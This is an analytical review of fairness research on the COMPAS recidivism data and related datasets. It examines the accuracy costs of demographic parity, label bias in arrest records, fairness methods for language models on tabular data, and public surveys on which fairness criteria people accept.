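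The COMPAS results for the demographic parity gap give little support to Farayola and colleagues' conclusion that combined methods consistently beat single ones. Exponentiated gradient alone did about as well as most combinations. In three cases, adding reweighing to a pair of other methods left all ten reported figures unchanged. Either the weights had no effect once the other methods had run, or someone copied the rows by mistake.

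Two of the six single methods widened the demographic parity gap on COMPAS instead of narrowing it, and four of the six did so on RisCanvi, where the gap was small to begin with. A developer can't assume that a method has worked without measuring the gap again on new data.

The reported RisCanvi accuracies are between 66 and 74 percent. Only 464 of the 2,855 people with a recorded outcome returned to prison, so a model that flagged nobody would be correct for about 84 percent of them. Either the reported accuracies come from resampled data, or every model was less accurate than one that flagged nobody.

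### Changing as few predictions as possible

An organisation that has already tested a model with its own experts may not want to replace it. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that corrects an existing model while changing few of its predictions and keeping those changes understandable to people.

Their method converts the old score to log-odds and multiplies the log-odds by a factor that depends on the person's characteristics. For example, an old score of 0.6 has log-odds of 0.41. A factor of 1 leaves the score unchanged, while a factor of −0.5 turns 0.41 into −0.2, which corresponds to a score of 0.45, and the person is no longer flagged. Only a negative factor can change whether someone is flagged. Training penalises factors far from 1 and scores from which a second network can predict the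 person's race. After training, the method does not require anyone's race.

In the COMPAS example, the ratio of the two selection rates rose from 0.60 to 0.78, just short of four-fifths. Accuracy fell from 66 to 62 percent, and 8 percent of predictions changed. For accuracy to drop by four points, about 6 percent of all predictions must have gone from right to wrong and 2 percent from wrong to right, so about three quarters of the changes introduced an error.

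The paper reports a ratio rather than a gap. If the model flagged about 58 percent of black defendants throughout, as COMPAS does, the gap fell from roughly 23 percentage points to 13. That would be close to the figure Kher and colleagues found for models that don't use race.

At similar levels of accuracy and parity, the new method changed fewer predictions than the alternatives, but only slightly fewer when it removed little of the disparity. Di Gennaro and colleagues also included two methods that do use race when making predictions. These generally had the best trade-off between accuracy and parity, as the researchers expected.

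Minimizing the number of changed predictions can favor a harmful way of reaching parity. The researchers prove that, for a fixed number of changes, the ratio rises most if all the changes go to one group. In ProPublica's general file, COMPAS flagged 2,174 black defendants and 854 white ones. To reach parity, a developer could remove the flag from 888 black defendants or add it to 589 white ones. Adding flags takes a third fewer changes because there are fewer white defendants, but it makes 589 people worse off and nobody better off. It labels more people dangerous, whereas the equivalent step in lending would be to approve more loans.

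### The cost in public safety

A court may care more about crime than about accuracy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that, in a court that detains 30 percent of defendants, imposing parity with a separate cut-off for each race would lead released defendants to commit 9 percent more violent crime.

They score a rule by the number of violent crimes it prevents, minus a fixed amount for each detention. They call this score "immediate utility" because it leaves out longer-term effects. It also treats every violent crime as equally serious.

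A 9 percent increase in violent crime may correspond to only a small loss of accuracy. The study had 3,377 defendants, and the violent arrest rates of 21 and 12 percent in the later analysis imply that about 580 of them were violent reoffenders. If the court released 70 percent of defendants and did better than chance, it released fewer than 410 of those reoffenders, so a 9 percent increase would add at most 37. Because the number of detainees is fixed, each extra reoffender the court releases also means that it detains one more person who would not have reoffended. The increase therefore represents at most 74 more mistakes, or about two percentage points of accuracy.

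This is in line with the other experiments that used race. It also shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of the harm from imposing parity. A two-point drop in accuracy could mean 37 more people who commit a violent offence, and we can't tell from the accuracy figure whether that is acceptable.

### Other datasets

Kher and colleagues trained the same models on data about bank marketing, income, credit card defaults and coupons, so we can check whether COMPAS is typical. The table compares ordinary logistic regression with the version with a penalty of 100. "Constant" is the accuracy of giving everyone the more common label.

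| Dataset (groups) | Positive labels | Constant | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary gap | Penalised accuracy | Penalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing (marital status) | 11.3% | 88.7% | 91.1% | 1.8 | 90.8% | 0.0 |
| Credit default (sex) | 22.1% | 77.9% | 80.9% | 1.0 | 80.1% | 0.5 |
| Adult income (race) | 23.9% | 76.1% | 85.4% | 9.2 | 84.4% | 0.7 |
| California income (five ethnic groups) | 41.1% | 58.9% | 81.8% | 36.1 | 74.4% | 3.9 |
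| COMPAS (race) | 47.1% | 52.9% | 67.1% | 26.2 | 57.5% | 6.4 |
| Coupons (sex) | 56.8% | 56.8% | 68.2% | 3.1 | 67.9% | 0.9 |

Imposing parity reduces accuracy more on COMPAS than on the other five datasets. The loss is small on the coupon and credit datasets, where the gap was already small. It is also small on the Adult data, even though the gap there is nine points without the parity constraint. Only 15 percent of the people in that dataset are non-white, so changing their predictions has little effect on overall accuracy.

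Apart from coupons, the three datasets with the rarest labels lose the least accuracy under parity, but this doesn't mean that parity preserves most of a model's benefit when labels are rare. A model that flags few people can't have a large gap, and a constant prediction is already nearly as accurate as the model. On the bank data, logistic regression is only 2.4 points more accurate than flagging nobody.

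An earlier experiment suggested that fairness reduces accuracy more when labels are imbalanced. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues trained neural networks on the Adult and COMPAS data with a *balanced loss*, which gives the two labels equal total weight. They combined it with two adversaries trained to predict a person's group, one among people with positive labels and one among people with negative labels. The method aims at equalised odds, though the demographic parity gap also fell. On the Adult data, where 24.6 percent of labels were positive, it was the only method that made the error rates of men and women nearly equal, but it lost accuracy. On COMPAS, where 46.7 percent were positive, it had the best trade-off of the methods they compared. They reported the results only in graphs, so the size of the effects is hard to judge.

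The loss of accuracy on the Adult data may have nothing to do with fairness. Like the weights in the previous section, a balanced loss moves the cut-off to the overall base rate, here 0.246, so the model predicts an income above $50,000 for many people who probably earn less. For COMPAS the cut-off hardly moves. The researchers also tested a version of their method that used an ordinary loss for the predictions, and on COMPAS it did only slightly worse. The experiment is good evidence that a balanced loss reduces accuracy when labels are uneven. It can't show that parity reduces accuracy less when labels are balanced, and in Kher and colleagues' figures parity reduced accuracy much less on the Adult data than on COMPAS.

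### What weak predictions can reveal

No model in these experiments is right about much more than two thirds of the COMPAS defendants, and more sophisticated models don't help. In 2018 Dressel and Farid compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online, each of whom read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed whether they would reoffend. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, the participants' overall accuracy was 62 percent, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a model using only age and the number of previous convictions did at least as well as COMPAS, with an accuracy of about 67 percent. The three-question decision tree above has almost the same accuracy. A review of the field, *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, likewise found that logistic regression and more complex models such as random forests predict reoffending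 about equally well.

(The review gives an average accuracy of 0.81, which seems to put COMPAS to shame. But accuracy depends on how common the outcome is. In the larger violent file, a model that flags nobody reaches 0.89.)

Models predict recidivism in the COMPAS data only weakly, which limits what a trade-off curve can show. The best model is only 14 percentage points more accurate than a useless one, and with about 2,000 people in the test set, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of plus or minus two points. Most differences between neighbouring methods are smaller than that. A study that reports a fairer model with "no loss of accuracy" may have used a test set too small to detect the loss.

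The curve also applies only to predictions based on the seven facts about each person that the models were given, and a tool with better information could have a very different curve. A tool with perfect information would have a gap of 13 points, half that of logistic regression, and could reach parity by making errors on about 5 percent of defendants, all of them white. The models here make far more errors than that, for reasons other than parity.

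Accuracy is also a poor way to detect bias when predictions are this weak. Kher and colleagues deliberately biased one model by relabeling 40 percent of the white reoffenders in its training data as non-reoffenders. Compared with the ordinary model, its demographic parity gap almost doubled, to 43 points, but its accuracy on the unaltered test labels fell only 2.4 points, to 64.1 percent.

All these studies of the general file use ProPublica's labels, including the extra reoffenders Barenstein identified. They also treat recorded arrests as the truth about who reoffended, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that this exaggerates what is lost by imposing parity.

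### Language models

Large language models can also make predictions from table rows written as text. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, a 2025 conference paper, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues tested four ways to bring such predictions closer to parity between men and women. They used the Adult data, German credit records, and two sets of US census survey data on income and public health coverage, but not COMPAS. The models included Llama 3, Mistral, Mixtral and Claude Sonnet.

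The first approach adds a sentence about fairness to the instructions. A language model writes the sentence, receives the resulting selection rates, and tries again, for 100 rounds. An instruction to produce parity does not guarantee it. In an example from the paper, the model was instructed to give women and men the positive label with equal probability, but it gave the label to 23 percent of women and 35 percent of men.

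Like the penalty on logistic regression, the second approach penalises the difference between men's and women's chances of a positive label during training. It leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts 50 artificial tokens at the start of the prompt, each a list of numbers rather than a word. It uses the model's own earlier predictions as labels, so it needs no real ones.

The third approach puts solved examples in the prompt, chosen to steer the model towards parity. In the fourth, the model makes predictions for a batch of people, compares the shares of men and women it labelled positive, and revises some answers if the shares are far apart. As with separate cut-offs, the drawback is that whether a woman gets a loan could depend on her sex, and here it could also depend on who else was in her batch.

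Cherepanova and colleagues report that the approaches improved parity while overall performance stayed high. The way they chose the best prompts probably makes the results look slightly better than they are. They measured accuracy on only 50 labelled examples, and with so few, a model that is right 80 percent of the time could easily score 70 or 90 percent. They also measured parity on the test set itself, so they picked prompts that happened to do well on the people used for the final evaluation.

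Kher and colleagues report gaps and accuracies for language models on text instead of tables. In one set of results, 56 older models classified 2,000 online comments as toxic or not toxic. Half of the comments mentioned black people and half mentioned white people, and 29.4 percent were toxic. The most accurate model was right 72.2 percent of the time and had a gap of 9.1 points. Another was right 72.0 percent of the time and had a gap of 23.1 points. Four models had a gap of zero and an accuracy of 70.6 percent, the same as a model that never calls a comment toxic. Fifty of the 56 models were no more accurate than that.

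They also had 16 small language models predict people's occupations, from a list of 28, using 30,000 online biographies. The gap here is the share of women's predictions that would have to change for their mix of predicted occupations to match the men's. The most accurate model was right 74.6 percent of the time and had a gap of 23.5 points. The model with the smallest gap, 13.3 points, was right 28.7 percent of the time.

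## Studies of biased labels: when the base-rate difference is in doubt

A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the COMPAS labels record only whether police arrested him. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the labels exaggerate the first group's offending relative to the second's. A model can then predict the labels well and still be wrong about crime. This is the strongest argument for demographic parity, because imposing parity may improve a model's predictions of crime even though it makes the model less accurate about arrests.

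Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and half of each group will reoffend. In each group, 600 people have long criminal records, and 420 of them will reoffend. The other 400 have short records, and 80 of them will reoffend. Police catch 90 percent of the reoffenders in group A but only 60 percent of those in group B, and they arrest no innocent people. The recorded base rates are therefore 45 percent for A and 30 percent for B, although the true rate is 50 percent in both.

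A model that uses people's neighbourhoods as an input can distinguish the groups. Someone with a long record has a 63 percent chance of arrest in group A and a 42 percent chance in group B. The most accurate way to predict arrests is therefore to flag the 600 people with long records in group A and nobody in group B. The table compares this rule with two that satisfy parity. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a less effective police force, which catches 80 percent of reoffenders in group A and 50 percent in group B.

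| Rule | Right about arrests (90/60) | Right about offending (90/60) | Right about arrests (80/50) | Right about offending (80/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag long records in A only | 70.3% | 62.0% | 71.1% | 62.0% |
| Parity: flag long records in both | 65.5% | 74.0% | 62.1% | 74.0% |
| Parity: flag nobody | 62.5% | 50.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |

With the more effective police force, the best parity rule loses almost five points of accuracy measured against arrest records but gains twelve points measured against actual offending. A developer who had only the records would report a loss of accuracy, even though the change had prevented 240 mistakes.

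Parity does not guarantee this improvement. With the less effective force, the rule that best fits the arrest records while satisfying parity flags nobody. A developer who imposed parity and otherwise trained on the records would choose that rule, and accuracy in predicting offending would fall from 62 to 50 percent, even though the two groups offend equally.

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, warn about this problem. They imagine a fair world that researchers can see only through biased data, and point out that a method can move further from the fair world if it changes the wrong people's labels. In their model of label bias, the chance that a label is wrong depends only on the person's group and true outcome, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Then, within each group,

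recorded risk = a × true risk + b × (1 − true risk)

where a is the chance that the records show an offender as an offender, and b is the chance that they show an innocent person as one. In the first version of the example, b is zero and a is 0.9 or 0.6. A true risk of 0.5 therefore appears as 0.45 in group A and 0.30 in group B. Someone who knew these numbers could use them as separate cut-offs and would flag long records in both groups, without having to impose parity.

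Researchers can sometimes measure the true outcome as well as the biased label. Favier and colleagues describe an American health care algorithm that used the cost of people's care to represent how much care they needed. Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score, because less money had historically gone to black patients with the same needs. Nobody has a comparable second measure of offending for the people in the COMPAS data.

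### Two assumptions about the labels

Without such a measure, anyone choosing a fairness criterion has to assume something about how the records relate to the truth. Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, analyse two assumptions from earlier work by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian. The first, "We're All Equal", is that the true outcome is equally common in every group. The second, "What You See Is What You Get", is that each person's recorded label is the true outcome. (Favier and colleagues use "We're All Equal" for a different idea, that people with the same characteristics have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group.)

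Yeom and Tschantz say a model *amplifies disparity* if its output differs more between groups than the true outcome does. For yes-or-no predictions, this means the demographic parity gap is larger than the true base-rate difference. They say an assumption supports a criterion if, under that assumption, the criterion rules out amplification but still allows a perfect predictor. The table gives their results for cases where only one of the assumptions holds.

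| Criterion | Groups are truly equal | Records are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Supported | Prevents amplification but rules out a perfect predictor |
| Equalised odds | Allows amplification | Supported |
| Predictive parity | Allows amplification | Allows amplification |

The result for equalised odds follows from the earlier proof that a model satisfying it cannot have a demographic parity gap larger than the recorded base-rate difference. If the records are accurate, the gap cannot exceed the true difference either. But if the groups' true base rates are equal, any gap is amplification. In the example, a model with recorded true and false positive rates of 0.7 and 0.3 in both groups would satisfy equalised odds and have a gap of six points, none of which would reflect a real difference in offending.

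Predictive parity allows almost any demographic parity gap. Yeom and Tschantz prove this with a model whose output is little more than a person's group membership. Calibration limits the difference in average scores between groups, but not the gap at a particular cut-off.

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption is often true, so they also consider cases in between. If a fraction α of the recorded difference is real, a model avoids amplification when its gap is no more than α times the recorded difference. Setting α to zero gives demographic parity. In ProPublica's general file, the recorded difference is 12 points and the gap in the COMPAS scores is 24 points, so COMPAS fails this test for every α from 0 to 1.

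That does not prove that COMPAS is biased. As shown earlier, a tool that estimates every risk correctly and applies a single cut-off can also produce a gap twice the base-rate difference. Yeom and Tschantz treat amplification as a reason to investigate a model. They offer no algorithm for removing it because they think removing it would treat the symptom rather than the cause. Like the gap, their test can miss unequal error rates.

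Choosing the wrong α can limit accuracy. If half of the 12-point difference were real and a court imposed exact parity, accuracy in predicting actual offending, averaged over the two groups, could not exceed 97 percent. This is Zhao and Gordon's bound applied to true outcomes instead of recorded ones, and it is just as weak, since no recidivism model comes close to 97 percent.

### Simulated label bias

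Researchers can test the argument by creating the true labels themselves. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated data in which every person had two labels, a true one that was independent of their group and a recorded one that might be biased. A single setting controlled how often the bias occurred. The researchers trained classifiers on the biased labels and gave some of them a stronger penalty for violating parity. The penalty, which Kher and colleagues also used on COMPAS, was the squared difference between the groups' average scores.

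On simulated COMPAS data, the fairer classifiers were less accurate when tested against the biased labels but more accurate when tested against the true labels. Nearly all studies of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy use the first kind of test, because real datasets contain only the recorded labels.

The penalty needs no labels, so a developer can also apply it to people whose outcomes are unknown. Wick and colleagues found that doing so improved both accuracy and fairness. It also helped with *selection bias*, which occurs when the people in the training data are unrepresentative. ProPublica's files have this bias because of the extra reoffenders they include.

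The simulation assumes that the groups are equal, so it can't show that they are. Wick and colleagues acknowledge this and advise readers to reject their conclusions for any data where the assumption fails. They also argue that the result was not inevitable, because a random classifier satisfies parity too. This is a reasonable defence, since parity made things worse in one version of the example above. According to NeurIPS's decision on *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), the reviewers agreed to accept the paper despite finding its experimental validation lacking, and one said it had already changed how they thought about algorithmic fairness.

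*Formal Group Fairness and Accuracy in Automated Decision Making* (Langenberg, Ma and colleagues, 2023) adds synthetic people to the real COMPAS data to offset the different labels of black and white defendants. It tests something different from the earlier experiment, so it is not a replication. The table shows the results for its logistic regression.

| Where they added synthetic people | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
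|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.5% | 26.1 |
| Training data only | 67.4% | 22.5 |
| Training and test data | 67.6% | 0.1 |

The gap disappeared without reducing accuracy only when the test data included synthetic people. Among real defendants it remained at 22.5 points. The last row would be the relevant one if the synthetic people represented the true behaviour of the two groups, but this assumption is disputed.

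### COMPAS scores as labels

Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai apply the argument about biased labels to the real COMPAS data in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They argue that COMPAS should predict violent crime and that arrests are a racially biased substitute for it. They conclude that parity can make COMPAS less accurate at predicting arrests without making it less accurate at predicting violent crime.

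For most of their analysis, however, the outcome is the COMPAS score, not a new arrest. Their main dataset has 60,789 rows, divided equally among the three scales for recidivism, violence and failure to appear. They call it the COMPAS training dataset, but it contains the scores that COMPAS produced. A study of these scores can show how Northpointe's tool treats different people, but not whether arrest records misrepresent offending, because the comparison includes no measure of arrests or offending.

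Their first finding is that black people receive scores 12 to 19 percent higher than people who are otherwise alike, including in criminal history. But the variables they list include sex, year of birth, marital status, custody status and a supervision level that appears to be COMPAS's own recommendation, and not prior offences or the current charge. If the analysis left out criminal history, the estimates combine any effect of race with the effect of longer records, even though the methods are described as causal.

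The size of the estimates is also hard to interpret. An estimate of 0.12 could mean a difference of 12 percentage points in the chance of a high-risk rating, or about an eighth of a point on the ten-point scale, neither of which is the same as a score 12 percent higher.

For their second finding, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression to predict who had a high-risk rating, which they define as a score of at least 6 in the text and at least 5 in an appendix. In the data, other people were 0.48 times as likely as black people to have a high-risk rating. In the model's predictions the ratio was 0.38. They conclude that AI models worsen the bias in their data. (They attribute 21 percent of the final bias to the model, but on their own measure its share is 17 percent.)

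They attribute the change to biased arrest data, but this model learned from COMPAS ratings. The cut-off is a more likely explanation, because it can enlarge a difference between groups even when the risk estimates are correct. The ratio also tends to fall when a model flags fewer people, as it did when the COMPAS cut-off rose from 5 to 8. The finding is a useful warning about replacing scores with yes-or-no predictions, but it is not evidence about policing.

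### Accuracy under parity

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then searched for a model that satisfied parity and compared it with an ordinary one. They measured accuracy first against the COMPAS ratings and then against recorded reoffending, using the data with Barenstein's correction for the latter. For reoffending, they published counts of correct and incorrect predictions for 1,244 people. The last two rows below come from those counts.

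| Outcome | Group | Ordinary model | Parity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS rating | Black | 76.0% | 52.5% |
| COMPAS rating | Others | 81.9% | 78.2% |
| Recorded reoffending | Black | 72.6% | 59.4% |
| Recorded reoffending | Others | 75.8% | 72.4% |

The first two rows show only how often each model agreed with COMPAS. COMPAS rates a far larger share of black people than white people as high risk, so a model with equal selection rates must often disagree with it. The fall in agreement from 76 to 52.5 percent therefore does not show that parity makes a model worse at predicting crime, or even arrests.

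The last two rows do concern arrests, and accuracy falls there too, because the parity model flagged very few people. The ordinary model flagged 218 of the 621 black defendants and 82 of the 623 others, while the parity model flagged 14 black defendants and 9 others. The parity model identified 20 of the 441 people who reoffended, compared with 210 for the ordinary model. Its accuracy was 65.9 percent, and a model that flagged nobody would have had an accuracy of 64.5 percent.

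Cofone and Khern-am-nuai emphasise that the number of people wrongly flagged fell by more than 96 percent in both groups, but almost any model that stops flagging people would achieve this. Such a model is close to the rule in the worked example that satisfies parity by flagging nobody. That rule is wrong about half of the people even when the groups offend equally.

They argue for their claim about accuracy on violent crime but never measure it. The claim may be correct simply because few defendants have a recorded violent reoffence, so a model that flags almost nobody will be right about most people. If between 8 and 11 percent of the 1,244 defendants went on to commit a violent offence, that would be roughly 100 to 140 people. The parity model flagged only 23 people, so it would have missed at least three quarters of the violent reoffenders.

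Their test of equalised odds gives better support for the view that a model can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy on recorded reoffending fell only from 76.5 to 75.9 percent, while the demographic parity gap fell from 26 to 15 points. The model still identified 180 reoffenders, down from 290. But it did not equalise the error rates for recorded reoffending, since it flagged 49 percent of black reoffenders and 28 percent of other reoffenders.

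An earlier mortgage study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai has a similar limitation because its labels were lenders' decisions from 2019. A fairness constraint increased the number of black applicants the model approved from 4,722 to 12,494, while accuracy fell by about three points. Some of the extra "errors" may be good borrowers whom lenders had unfairly rejected, and others may be people who would have defaulted. Telling them apart would require repayment records, which rejected applicants don't have.

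### How biased are arrests?

There is stronger evidence that arrests are biased than that demographic parity corrects for the bias. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a meta-analysis by Kochel, Wilson and Mastrofski, which consistently found that police were more likely to arrest black suspects than white ones. They also cite Lantz and Wenger, who compared people who had taken part in the same crime and estimated that police were more than twice as likely to arrest a black person as a white person.

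The bias is clearest for drugs. In national figures, black people make up 29 percent of those arrested for drug offences but an estimated 12.5 percent of people who use illegal drugs. Black and white people are about equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but police arrest black people for possession at roughly twice the rate.

Corbett-Davies and Goel consider arrests for violent offences less biased than drug arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that, after allowing for poverty, neighbourhood crime and policing, the data do not support the idea that black people commit more violent crime. But the case for parity depends on whether the base rates are equal, not on why they differ. If poverty contributes to crime and one group is poorer, that group can have a higher base rate even if race itself makes no difference.

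The article also cites a study of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched people in the street. It reports that 11 percent of stops of white people led to an arrest, compared with 2.5 percent of stops of black people, which suggests that police stopped black people on weaker evidence. This difference is evidence of bias in whom police stop, but it doesn't measure what share of offenders they catch in each group.

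None of this evidence comes from Broward County. Applying it there requires assuming that the county's police behaved like police elsewhere and that the mix of offences was similar.

### What the Broward records can't settle

In Barenstein's corrected data, 42.8 percent of black defendants and 30.2 percent of white defendants have a positive label. The true rates depend on how many reoffenders the police caught. If they caught 60 percent of the white reoffenders and arrested no innocent people, the true rate for white defendants would be about 50 percent. The table shows what the rate for black defendants would be.

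| Share of black reoffenders caught | True rate, black | True rate, white | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 50% | 21 |
| 70% | 61% | 50% | 11 |
| 85% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 95% | 45% | 50% | −5 |

Every row would produce the same arrest records, so no analysis of those records can show which row is correct. The groups' true rates are equal only in the third row. In the first row, police treat the races identically and miss the same share of offending in both groups. The records therefore understate the higher rate by more, and the true difference is larger than the recorded one. Yeom and Tschantz's in-between assumptions do not cover this case, because their α cannot exceed 1.

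For the true rates to be equal, police would have to catch black reoffenders about 1.4 times as often as white ones. Lantz and Wenger's estimate of more than twice as often makes this plausible, but it is for a single offence, whereas the COMPAS label is positive after one or more arrests in two years. Suppose each offence leads to arrest 20 percent of the time for a black person and 10 percent for a white person. A black person who commits one offence is then twice as likely as a white person who does so to have a positive label. After ten offences each, the black person is only 1.4 times as likely to have one (89 percent compared with 65 percent), because most people who offend that often are arrested at least once.

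Parity would not always be the right correction, even if the true rates were equal. It was right in the worked example because the two groups had the same mix of long and short records. If the spread of risk differs between groups, a correct tool can have a gap despite equal base rates, as explained earlier, and imposing parity would make the tool less accurate.

Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore argue that imposing a formal criterion does not generally fix biased labels, and that it is better to choose outcomes and inputs with less bias. Goel, Zanger-Tishler and Nyarko later argued for leaving out a person's neighbourhood when police patrol some areas more heavily, because including it can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of crime worse. Leaving it out would be enough in the first version of the worked example, since the model would then flag everyone with a long record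 in both groups. In the COMPAS data, models also rely heavily on defendants' prior offences, which come from police and court records too, so leaving out the neighbourhood would not be enough.

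## Surveys: whether people regard equal selection rates as fair

Choosing a fairness criterion is partly a moral decision that arrest records can't settle, so some researchers have surveyed the public. The best-known study, *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019), found strong support for demographic parity. Most later studies have not, and much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what the researchers asked and what they told participants first.

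### Which algorithm is more discriminatory?

Srivastava and her co-authors recruited 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Half assessed predictions of reoffending and were asked to imagine judges using them for bail and sentencing. The other half assessed predictions of skin cancer.

Each participant took up to 20 tests. Each test showed the race, sex and true outcome of ten imaginary people, along with two algorithms' predictions for them. The participant chose the algorithm that seemed more discriminatory and explained why. The two algorithms in each test made the same number of correct predictions.

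Nobody had to name a definition of fairness, because the researchers inferred it from the choices. They considered four definitions and began by giving each a probability of 25 percent. After every answer they updated the probabilities. Suppose a follower of demographic parity would choose algorithm 1 with probability 0.7, and a follower of any other definition would choose it with probability 0.4. If a participant chooses algorithm 1 in the first test, the probability that she follows parity rises to

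(0.25 × 0.7) / (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.4) ≈ 0.37

Software then picked the next test from 9,262 possibilities, choosing the one that would best distinguish between the remaining definitions. In simulations, about 20 tests chosen this way could identify the definition that an artificial participant followed, compared with at least 600 tests chosen at random.

The table shows the share of participants whom the researchers matched to each definition with a probability above 80 percent.

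| Scenario | Demographic parity | Equal accuracy | Predictive parity | Equal false negative rates | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 80% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 14% |
| Skin cancer | 73% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The result surprised the researchers, who had predicted that most people would want equal error rates for reoffending and equal accuracy for cancer. It also held across different groups of people. In the reoffending scenario, for example, 80 percent of liberals and 74 percent of conservatives gave answers that matched demographic parity.

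However, the four definitions did not include equal false positive rates, the subject of ProPublica's main complaint about COMPAS. The researchers added that definition in a follow-up with 50 people per scenario, but removed demographic parity. About a third of the participants in the reoffending scenario matched equal false positive rates, and half matched none of the definitions. Srivastava and colleagues take the unmatched half as further support for parity, which is reasonable. But neither experiment included both definitions, so some of the 80 percent might have fitted equal false positive rates better.

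Counting how many people of each race an algorithm flags is also much easier than working out an error rate. One typical explanation from someone matched to parity was "It expected only black females to reoffend", which doesn't mention who did reoffend. To test whether difficulty was the reason, the researchers gave 20 people per scenario a version that calculated the measures for them. Parity still matched 17 of the 20 for reoffending, but only 9 of the 20 for cancer. (The paper calls both a majority.)

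### Parity at no cost

The two algorithms in each test were equally accurate, so participants never had to give up accuracy to get parity. Suppose three of five black defendants and one of five white defendants reoffend, and consider three algorithms.

| Algorithm | Black defendants flagged | White defendants flagged | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses two black reoffenders | 1 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
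| Wrongly flags one black defendant, misses the white reoffender | 4 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| Perfect predictor | 3 | 1 | 10 of 10 |

The experiment could compare the first algorithm with the second, which people might understandably call more discriminatory. It could not compare the first with the third, the comparison in which demographic parity and accuracy conflict. One participant noticed the problem and asked, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

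A hiring survey by Yokota and Nakao (2025), reported in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, did include such comparisons. It showed 837 American crowd workers ten job applicants at a time, with each applicant's race, expertise and actual result. Participants chose the better of two models, twenty times. Both models were right about eight of the applicants and gave opposite predictions for the other two, who were chosen at random. Exactly one model was right about each of those two, so in about half of the pairs of models, one model was right about all ten applicants.

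The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to seven measures, then grouped people with similar weights. About 89 percent fell into two groups with no particular interest in any fairness measure. The group that favoured the ratio form of demographic parity had 22 people, under 3 percent.

This suggests that support for parity is much weaker when accuracy can vary, but the evidence is poor. Twenty choices are very few for estimating seven weights, especially when the measures overlap. Asking which model is "better" prompts people to think about accuracy, just as asking which is "more discriminatory" prompts them to compare groups. Nearly 95 percent of the participants reported having built a machine learning model, so either they were a very unusual group or they answered carelessly.

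### How much accuracy people would give up

In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (2025), Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues asked people directly about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Their first experiment had 1,975 participants, recruited to match the US adult population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant chose between two algorithms twelve times, four times each for loans, insurance and healthcare. The "equal treatment" algorithm ignored characteristics such as sex and race and was more accurate, but it misclassified one group more often. The "equal impact" algorithm removed that difference but was less accurate.

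The researchers worried that percentages were too abstract, so they ran a second experiment on loans with 594 people. It used concrete numbers, such as 25 of every 100 qualified women wrongly denied a loan, compared with 5 of every 100 qualified men. The table shows the estimated share of participants who chose the equal impact algorithm.

| Accuracy lost (points) | First experiment | Second experiment |
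|---|---|---|
| 2 | not tested | 83% |
| 5 | 65% | 68% |
| 10 | 56% | 38% |
| 15 | not tested | 15% |
| 20 | 39% | excluded because of a misprint |

Most people would give up a little accuracy, but few in the second experiment would give up a lot. People were also more willing to give up accuracy when the disparity was larger. In the second experiment, support was 29 percent when the difference in wrongful denials was 4 points and 73 percent when it was 20 points.

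The setting made little difference in the first experiment, with 55 percent choosing equal impact for loans, 54 percent for insurance and 52 percent for healthcare. Political affiliation mattered far more, with estimates of 66 percent for Democrats, 54 percent for independents and 33 percent for Republicans. Women chose equal impact more often than men (62 and 49 percent), and black participants more often than white participants (66 and 54 percent). Age had no detectable effect.

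None of this measures support for demographic parity, because "equal impact" meant equal rates of error. In their introduction, Mourali and colleagues set aside equal selection rates as "a rather crude measure" because they don't account for whether applicants are creditworthy. If people felt the same about equal selection rates as about equal error rates, most would probably accept the loss of up to four points that Farayola and colleagues found on COMPAS and reject the eleven-point loss in Kher and colleagues' models. But the methods with the smaller loss probably relied on defendants' race, which some people would object to.

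The description of the algorithms may also have raised support. Participants in the second experiment read that the accurate algorithm could have unequal effects because of historical biases in the data. The materials did not give the separate shares of men and women who would repay, so participants could not judge whether part of the difference came from unequal base rates.

In the example above, the equal impact algorithm wrongly denied 15 percent of qualified applicants of each sex. If there were equal numbers of qualified men and women, the total number of wrongful denials would be the same as before, and all of the lost accuracy would come from lending to people who default, which mainly hurts the bank. The public might be less willing to tolerate a less accurate bail tool, which would detain more harmless people or release more dangerous ones.

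### Participants who could see the base rates

In Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), *Utility on the brain*, 109 science and engineering students in a Zurich laboratory judged an employment agency that offers job coaching. The agency gives places to people who a model predicts will find a job afterwards, so a positive prediction benefits the person.

The students saw tables for black and white job seekers, which showed how many would find a job after coaching and how many the model selected. They could therefore see that the base rates differed. (The percentages in the paper don't fit together, but on either plausible reading the base rate was about 20 points higher for white job seekers.)

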